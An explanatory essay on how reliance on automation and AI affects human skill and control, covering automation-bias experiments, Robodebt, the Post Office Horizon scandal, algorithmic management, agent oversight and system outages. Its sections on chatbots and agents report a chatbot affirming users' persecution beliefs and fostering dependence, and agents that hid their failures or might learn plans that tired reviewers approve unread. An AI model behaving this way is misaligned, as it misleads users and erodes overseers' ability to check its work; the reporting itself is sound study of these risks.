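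Fan also reports a much larger study without random assignment, by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests, which a school could have mistaken for improvement, but fell in supervised ones. Other things changed in those years too, but this difference is hard to explain unless many students were getting help on the unsupervised tests.

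Reviews that pool many studies tend to find that AI helps, but they often combine results from people using AI with results from people tested without it afterwards. The underlying research also has problems. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard, and an analysis of mathematics teaching that found signs that favourable results were more likely to be published. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is weakening skills across a population. The companies that run chatbots can see millions of conversations but not what their users can do alone, and the experiments that test people alone have had about a thousand participants at most.

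### Feeling dependent

Surveys can cover more people and longer periods of use, but they record what people believe about themselves. Shen and Tamkin mention surveys in which frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking and office workers reported putting in less mental effort. Such surveys can't show whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first, because a person who dislikes hard thinking may use AI more for that reason.

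In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week what it means to depend on one. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent themselves, but they did not score as dependent on the existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction. The participants described dependence in more ordinary terms, as using a chatbot constantly, using it to save time, and handing over tasks they could have done themselves. Some also felt that their abilities had weakened and that they had lost confidence.

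They may be right about their abilities, but Milton and colleagues didn't test them. People do seem to have some idea of what they are missing. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more, and they had learned more. Several AI users said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

People can feel dependent on something they could easily give up, or depend on something without noticing. Casner's pilots had no reason to feel dependent on their flight computers, which they had used without trouble for most of their careers. With the computers switched off, 15 of the 16 pilots made at least one serious navigation error during the exercise.

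## Where do automated systems already restrict people?

Automated systems already affect who receives a welfare payment, who is charged with theft and who gets the next delivery job. Williamson's humanoids locked out the man who made them, but in the real cases somebody could usually have changed the outcome. They didn't, partly because people tend to follow a computer's output even when they have better information.

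### Following the prompt

The best-known experiment on this tendency, automation bias, used a simple imitation of a cockpit. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who had none. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker.

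Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions. For half the students, the aid announced events and which button to press. It was right 88 times, missed six events, and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Kind of event | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
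|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, the students who had it missed 41 per cent of events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65 per cent of the time, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown them the mistake.

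Yet the students with the aid did better overall. According to the paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed them, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Going by these figures, students with the aid gave about one more correct response for every eight events it got right, and about one fewer for every two it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have helped them overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, although a mistake about an engine fire would be more serious than most.

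The students guessed that the aid was right about four times in five, when its alerts and its instructions were each 94 per cent reliable, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they followed it. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds.

Experienced people do this too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards they said on a questionnaire that the message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

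Adding a second person doesn't seem to help much. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed events when the aid was silent, probably because silence gave them nothing to check.

Newer studies find the same tendency with AI advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right only about 45 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews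 studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that it was accurate. Having people record their own answer before they see the machine's can help, though some early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

An official who accepts a false debt bills somebody else for it, whereas a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine is on board and shares the danger.

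### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Centrelink, the welfare agency, calculated benefits by the fortnight because people's needs change as they gain and lose work. The tax office held only the total that each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often a year. A computer compared these totals with the earnings people had reported to Centrelink. If the two didn't match, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If they didn't respond or couldn't produce the records, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

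Suppose a fruit picker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other half she has no work and receives the full benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The rules, invented for this example, let a claimant earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every further dollar earned.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
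|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| What the average assumes she earned | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the average | None claimed | A$225 |

She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the system averages her A$20,800 for the year to A$800 a fortnight, and on those earnings she would be due only 550 − 0.5 × (800 − 150) = A$225. It therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$325 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$4,225.

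Averaging sometimes gives the right total. If another claimant earned A$600 one fortnight and A$1,000 the next, he would be due A$325 and then A$125, or A$450 in all. Averaging gives him A$225 twice, which is the same total. Anyone who tried the method on people with fairly regular work might have thought it was sound. But it produces false debts for people whose work comes in bursts, and many people on benefits work like that.

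To disprove the debt, the fruit picker would need payslips from an orchard she might have left years ago, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Previously, an official who suspected an overpayment could have asked the orchard, but now she had to find the evidence herself. Shifting this work to recipients made the checks very cheap for Centrelink. It had been investigating about 20,000 such cases a year, and by late 2016 it was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

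In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement with the victims found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. One was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. In 2025, the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million.

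Ministers and officials chose the averaging rule and could have stopped it at any time, so automation bias explains little of this. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without new legislation, but the royal commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet left out this advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers in 2017, and the scheme carried on. The computer only did a division sum, though it did so for hundreds of thousands of people. Clerks would have done the work far more slowly, and more of them would probably have noticed that the sums made no sense.

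### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the Post Office used a computer's figures to accuse people of theft. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to replace any money missing from their accounts. From 1999 they kept those accounts on Horizon, Fujitsu software that showed false shortfalls. Some paid out of their savings, and others went to prison.

A recent change in the law had made it easier to convict them. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed replacing this with a presumption that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, the Post Office supported the change and called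 the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The new rule took effect at about the time Horizon was introduced.

In the 1990s, the Post Office convicted about six subpostmasters or staff a year. Computer Weekly reports a rise of 766 per cent, which would make about 52 a year. Managers may have thought that better accounts were finally exposing thieves. Faults in the new software could also explain the increase, but a prosecutor who trusted the software had no reason to check for them.

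Even when a system is reliable, most of the people it flags can be innocent. If 10,000 branches each balanced their books once a month, they would produce 120,000 balances a year. Software that wrongly showed a shortfall in one balance in a thousand would produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by subpostmasters caused 60 real ones, two thirds of all the shortfalls would be false. An expert could truthfully tell a court that the software was right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a shortfall alone would still be poor evidence of theft.

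A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office had the evidence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew about bugs that would not be apparent to users and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. The article puts the number of convictions between 2000 and 2015 at over 700. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* says around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

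A group of subpostmasters won in the High Court in December 2019, where the judge found that computer errors could have caused the shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2024, Parliament overturned the remaining convictions by law. In July 2025, the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, which found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

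By 30 September 2026, Lloyd reports, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of claims. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that same year that MPs had complained that Fujitsu still hadn't said how much it would contribute. A 2024 report found that Capture, the pre-Horizon software that some branches used between 1992 and 2000, was probably faulty too. Yet Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting appeals involving Capture, although its chairman has told MPs that Parliament should overturn the convictions.

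The rule of evidence has changed much less than the compensation. The government asked for views on the rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025), and in September 2026 still listed it only as a closed call for evidence. One worry is that requiring proof that every device works could slow down cases that depend on large amounts of digital evidence. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that the ministry also pointed out that a new rule would not deal with people who deliberately hide evidence.

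Under the old section 69, the Post Office might simply have found a witness to swear that Horizon was working. A better rule would probably make prosecutors hand over the software's record of known faults, so the defence could check whether any of them might have caused the shortfall.

The presumption gave the computer some legal authority, because courts started by assuming its figures were right. But people decided to prosecute and withheld the evidence that would have corrected that assumption. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon was arguing with an organisation that had its own reasons not to believe him.

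### Managers made of software

Software also restricts people at work, most directly on platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. An app offers a courier a job, sets the price, monitors her and may close her account. She can turn a job down, but she may worry about losing bonuses or better jobs later. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), an appeal to European governments, reports that gig workers in several countries spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders. Some said that bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe work. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

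Low pay existed before software, and better technology alone wouldn't raise it. But software adds constant measurement, and a courier can't explain her circumstances to it. If a slow restaurant makes her late, a human supervisor who knows the restaurant might excuse the delay, but an automated rule that lowers her score for lateness will still apply unless somebody has written in an exception.

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to limit some automated management of workers. Platforms may not fire people by algorithm alone, and must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. They may not track workers who are off duty or predict who will join a union. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers also gain the right to contest significant decisions and have a human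 review them.

The directive also covers employment status. Many platforms treat their workers as self-employed, which leaves them without sick pay or a minimum wage. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include how the app monitors her and makes decisions about her, so the platform's own software may be the best evidence that it employs her, and a contract that calls her self-employed will carry little weight.

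EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft.

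Some workers had protection before the deadline. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023. But a courier generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has put it into law. The European Commission can take late governments to court and seek fines, but this process may take years.

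On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies when employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for such a decision. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the result and must tell the worker in writing that the system was used. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, although National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January. The act doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to.

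A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that it would have made businesses give notice when using "even the most innocuous tools". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The new act therefore leaves out most people who work for platforms. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that legislators removed the protections for gig workers.

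In National Law Review's example of how the review should work, software checks timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A human reviewer opens her file and sees that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the result against her. The review works because her file contains information the software didn't use. But the act also lets reviewers corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. If an official had checked the fruit picker's debt that way, using her annual earnings, the reviewed figure would still have been A$4,225.

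The cockpit experiment suggests that reviewers may follow software when it is wrong, even if they have independent information. If software wrongly flagged 100 employees for dismissal, and reviewers followed it as often as the students followed wrong instructions, they would dismiss 65 of them. A careful reviewer with an hour for each file should do much better than the students, who had only seconds to respond, but a reviewer with 200 files to clear by Friday might not.

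Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". Humans already control bossware, as people call this kind of software, but they are not the couriers and warehouse workers subject to it. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan.

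### Asking a chatbot what to do

Some people voluntarily let a chatbot make decisions that an employer or a government could never take from them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude over a week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that he believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't his own, or acts against his values. Taking advice or losing a skill doesn't count unless it leads to one of these, so a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered by this definition. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for such harm, using AI models to rate each conversation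 as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who thought that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, people repeatedly asked it what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its answers word for word. A few users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

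About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some conversations also showed evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief (0.048 per cent of all conversations) or regretting a message that Claude had written (0.018 per cent). One typical regret was "it wasn't me". These figures may well be too low, since people who regret taking advice don't always tell the chatbot.

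The figures could also be too high. Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with human ones and found that over 95 per cent were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" conversation that the AI rated "severe" would still pass. Because the conversations being counted are so rare, a small share of misread ordinary ones could make up much of the total, as with the false shortfalls at the Post Office.

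Conversations with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the risk was moderate or severe. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings.

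Unlike the people subjected to Robodebt or Horizon, a chatbot's user can close the window and ignore the advice, so if anyone restricts him, he does it himself. But companies have often trained chatbots on people's ratings, and if people rate a chatbot higher for agreeing with them or deciding for them, this training will make it do both more often. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores chatbot answers for use in training, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Users' ratings could lead a company to make them less independent even if it doesn't intend to.

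### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and often stop to ask a person for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents this way weakens the people who do it.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with workload. Besides doing her own work, the user of an agent has to follow its plan, judge each step and foresee what might go wrong. Suppose an agent asks for approval 150 times a day. Spending two minutes on each request would take her five hours, while clicking "approve" after five seconds would take about 13 minutes. Almost all the requests turn out to be harmless, so the quick way seems to work, and after a few weeks she may barely read them. They call this "approval fatigue".

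The loss of skill that Bainbridge described would then make even the two-minute reviews less likely to catch a mistake. Developers may also treat her approvals as a sign that the agent did well and use them to train it. The agent could then learn to write confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve them.

The first part of this argument is the most convincing because it relies on little more than arithmetic and Skitka's findings about people with reliable aids. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on the small study of essay writers' brain activity, which can't show that anyone lost a skill. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it, though the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma's study give it some support.

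They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. But people might still learn which requests deserve attention. A user who reads every request to delete files or spend money, and approves the rest without reading them, may be overseeing the agent sensibly. This works only if she can tell from the request which steps are dangerous, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures.

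Another objection is that better agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that perfect agents are unrealistic and that safety rules currently require human oversight. However, an imperfect agent could still make fewer mistakes than a tired reviewer, in which case removing the reviewer might do little harm. The organisation would then have to admit that the agent makes the decisions, and find someone else to answer for them. Keeping a person to click "approve" lets the organisation avoid this, and gives everyone else the impression that somebody has checked the decisions.

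Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that would change both the software and the workplace. An agent could group related steps so that a person reviews them together, and ask for approval only for steps that need human judgement. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work unaided, and stop rewarding them for speed. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of surveillance that managers could misuse.

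An agent can produce an outcome that nobody chose. Officials chose to average incomes in Robodebt, and Post Office staff chose to prosecute. But if a reviewer approves an agent's every step without reading it, neither she nor her employer has decided what the agent should do, although she has the authority to stop it. This is closer to government by machine than either Robodebt or the Post Office prosecutions. The employer still decides how many approvals to require and how much time to allow for them. If he plants 20 errors in a month and the reviewer catches three, he knows that the agent is making most of the decisions.

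## What happens when a machine that people rely on is taken away?

An employer may have the right to switch a system off and still be unable to manage without it. The most direct way to test this is to see what happens when the system stops. Some systems fail and come back within days, while governments or companies withdraw others for weeks or for good.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

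CrowdStrike's software watches a computer for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of file had 21 fields, but the program that read it had only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program didn't need a 21st value. The file sent on 19 July had a real condition in that field. The program looked for the missing value, read past the end of its list and crashed. Because part of the software runs in the innermost layer of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

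CrowdStrike's tests had missed the fault because they also used a wildcard in that field. An automatic checker then approved the new file on the assumption that the program would have 21 values. CrowdStrike also didn't try the file on a small group of customers first. If it had started with one computer in a hundred and noticed the crashes, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But these files describe new kinds of attack, so a slow release leaves the last customers to receive them exposed for longer. CrowdStrike now releases them in stages and lets customers choose when to install them.

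The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for the computers that had already crashed. Its software loads early as Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download a correction. GeekWire explained that somebody had to start each of these in safe mode and delete the file. Many organisations also encrypt their disks, so the person repairing them needed a 48-digit recovery key for each machine. At 15 minutes per computer, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. By 29 July, the number of computers running the software was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

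Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's update had hit less than one per cent of Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many organisations that run critical services had bought the same security software. Forster never explained how everything in his story could fail at once, but a faulty file shared by all its systems would cause such a failure.

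Some organisations could fall back on paper. British family doctors who lost their electronic records used paper notes and handwritten prescriptions, and airline staff in India wrote out boarding passes by hand. But Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its system for tracking crews couldn't catch up. Working out where thousands of pilots and cabin crew were, and which of them could legally fly next, was too big a job to do by hand. Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers manually and that the failure cost the airline $500 million, though CrowdStrike disputes how much of this was its fault.

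### An outage in the cloud

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, disrupted thousands of websites and apps. Two automated programs were updating the internet address of a database service. One was running late and replaced the current address with an old one, which the other then deleted because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to fix the mistake because the automation couldn't. The database was unreachable for nearly three hours, and the resulting problems lasted about fifteen hours in total.

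Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects complaints about outages, counted more than 17 million reports about over 3,500 companies. The count is a rough measure because one person can report several times and a complaint about a game counts as much as one about a bank. Some losses were slight. Owners of an internet-connected mattress cover made by Eight Sleep couldn't change its temperature, because they relied on a distant data centre for something a switch on the bed could have done. The company soon added a way to control the cover from a phone without the internet.

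Outages this short mostly show who has kept a backup, rather than which skills people have lost. A doctor who has used a computer for years can still write a prescription by hand, and most people can put off other work until the system returns.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return about four weeks later. Programmers in nearby countries still had access, so researchers used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare them with programmers in Italy.

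*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, attracted attention for claiming that Italian programmers' output fell by about half. This figure refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4 per cent of the GitHub users who named an employer published a release. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no change in these users' total activity, and no effect on users who named no employer. They suspected that people had lost time getting round the block, since Italians were also searching more for software that could do this.

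A year later the same researchers replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users over the first four working days. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two of those days, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly worse, but only on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Perhaps the beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. This was plausible in 2023, when a test the paper cites found errors in 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions.

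Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Italian programmers produced 6.4 per cent less code-related work during the ban, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6 per cent more. Beginners' output depended most on ChatGPT in this study, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Perhaps beginners do better without it for four days, on work they already understand, but worse over four weeks, as new problems come up. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different measures and compared Italy with different countries.

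The 6.4 per cent fall is an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the users' output must have fallen by about 26 per cent. But they could still use other AI tools, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The ban therefore shows moderate reliance at most. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, which left little time to lose a skill. Programmers now hand far more of their work to AI, so the same ban would probably hurt much more today.

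Bonabi and colleagues counted the languages people used but did not test how well people understood them. The fall in new languages therefore need not contradict Shen and Tamkin, whose programmers learned less when AI helped them. AI may well encourage people to try more languages while they learn less about each.

### Losing a familiar chatbot

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been talking to for over a year. Many complained that the new model was cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have the old model back. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again.

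OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of its users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many had liked the model, because people who didn't pay could no longer choose it.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests, and for most of these users it could probably do whatever they had lost the skill to do themselves. They missed GPT-4o's manner, or the particular relationship they felt they had with it. It is hard to provide a fallback for that, since a replacement that answers every question correctly may still feel like a stranger. We can't tell from the protests how long the distress lasted, because people who get used to a new model tend to stop posting about the old one.

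### The accountants who had to start again

The best evidence about what happens when a machine is taken away after years of use comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), about an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers were studying automation there when several accountants mentioned struggling with work they used to do easily.

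The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, and the tax rules may spread it differently from the company's own accounts. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, the accounts write off €10,000 a year, and the tax rules allow a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax deduction is €25,000, so the accountant must record a difference of €15,000. In the second year the deduction is €18,750, which adds €8,750 and brings the total difference to €23,750. If a company has hundreds of machines and the differences go unrecorded for a few years, a mistake becomes very hard to trace.

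From 2008, specialised software did all this and produced a finished report for the tax office. It could also show how it had made its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at this. They sent the reports without checking them, though they were legally responsible for the contents. In 2015 the managers dropped the software because they wanted the whole firm on one system. They didn't realise how much the old software had been doing, and the new system had no equivalent function.

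Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation. One accountant recalled that they "didn't even know" the old software had recorded them or that somebody needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the software.

The firm had tried to prevent this by sending one accountant to outside training and having her or him teach the others. But a colleague admitted that she often stopped listening in these sessions because the software took care of everything, and the trained accountant left soon after the managers decided to drop the software. Two of the others had joined at about the time the software was introduced and had never learned the harder parts of the job. Bainbridge had feared the same would happen to the second generation of plant operators.

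The accountants asked for the automation back, but their managers thought they should understand the work themselves. So the accountants studied old client files to reconstruct what the software had done, read the tax law and asked colleagues in other departments. The managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

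The study covers one firm and relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the software's maker. Nobody tested the accountants at any stage. Any change of accounting system causes some mistakes, so the software may get too much of the blame. But a difficult changeover doesn't easily explain why professional accountants didn't know that a task existed.

According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considers automation highly beneficial and thinks his team was unprepared because it had become complacent. He may be right about the benefit, because the firm saved labour for seven years and much of the later trouble came from dropping the software without first listing what it did.

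*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for skill that stays missing after an organisation removes an AI system. The paper has no new data, and the accountants' recovery suggests that such a loss need not be permanent. Its stronger example is about losses to people outside the organisation. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

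### A model of delegation and skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a mathematical model to try to determine whether people could lose so much skill that they never recover. The model tracks people's skill (H) and the share of tasks they hand to AI (D). Both range from 0 to 1, as does the AI's ability (K).

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

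In the first equation, people gain skill by practising and lose it by delegating. They learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, which is why the model multiplies by 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε lets a person with no skill start again, very slowly. The last term represents forgetting, at a rate set by β.

In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy each other, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. D̄ is the average share people delegate, which equals D in the simplest version because everybody is alike.

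This example uses Park and colleagues' baseline values: α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The AI's ability is 0.9, skill starts at 0.8, and a tenth of the work is delegated at first. In the first step, practice adds 0.05 × 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0073 to skill and forgetting removes 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0024, so skill rises to about 0.805. Delegation rises from 0.100 to 0.109, half because the AI is better and half because of social pressure. Repeating this calculation gives the following results.

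| Step | Skill | Share of work delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 0.65 | Almost 1 |
| 50 | 0.30 | Almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.07 | Almost 1 |

People's skill rises slightly at first, so testing them during the first ten steps would show nothing wrong. By the time their skill has clearly declined, they have handed nearly everything over to the machine.

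The outcome depends as much on where people start as on the AI. If people begin with skill at 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent of their work, the same AI does them no harm. They are more skilled than the AI and few of their neighbours use it, so delegation shrinks towards zero and their skill approaches 1.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation. People's average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability reached 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to about 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85 and call the effect the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population.

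That number deserves little confidence. In the equations alone, people who start out skilled and independent can stay that way until the AI's ability reaches 1, so the sharp drop near 0.85 depends on how the simulation is set up. The simulation also uses scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation. Without scope, the run in the table still ends in full delegation when the AI's ability is only 0.79, a level that is safe in the simulation. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

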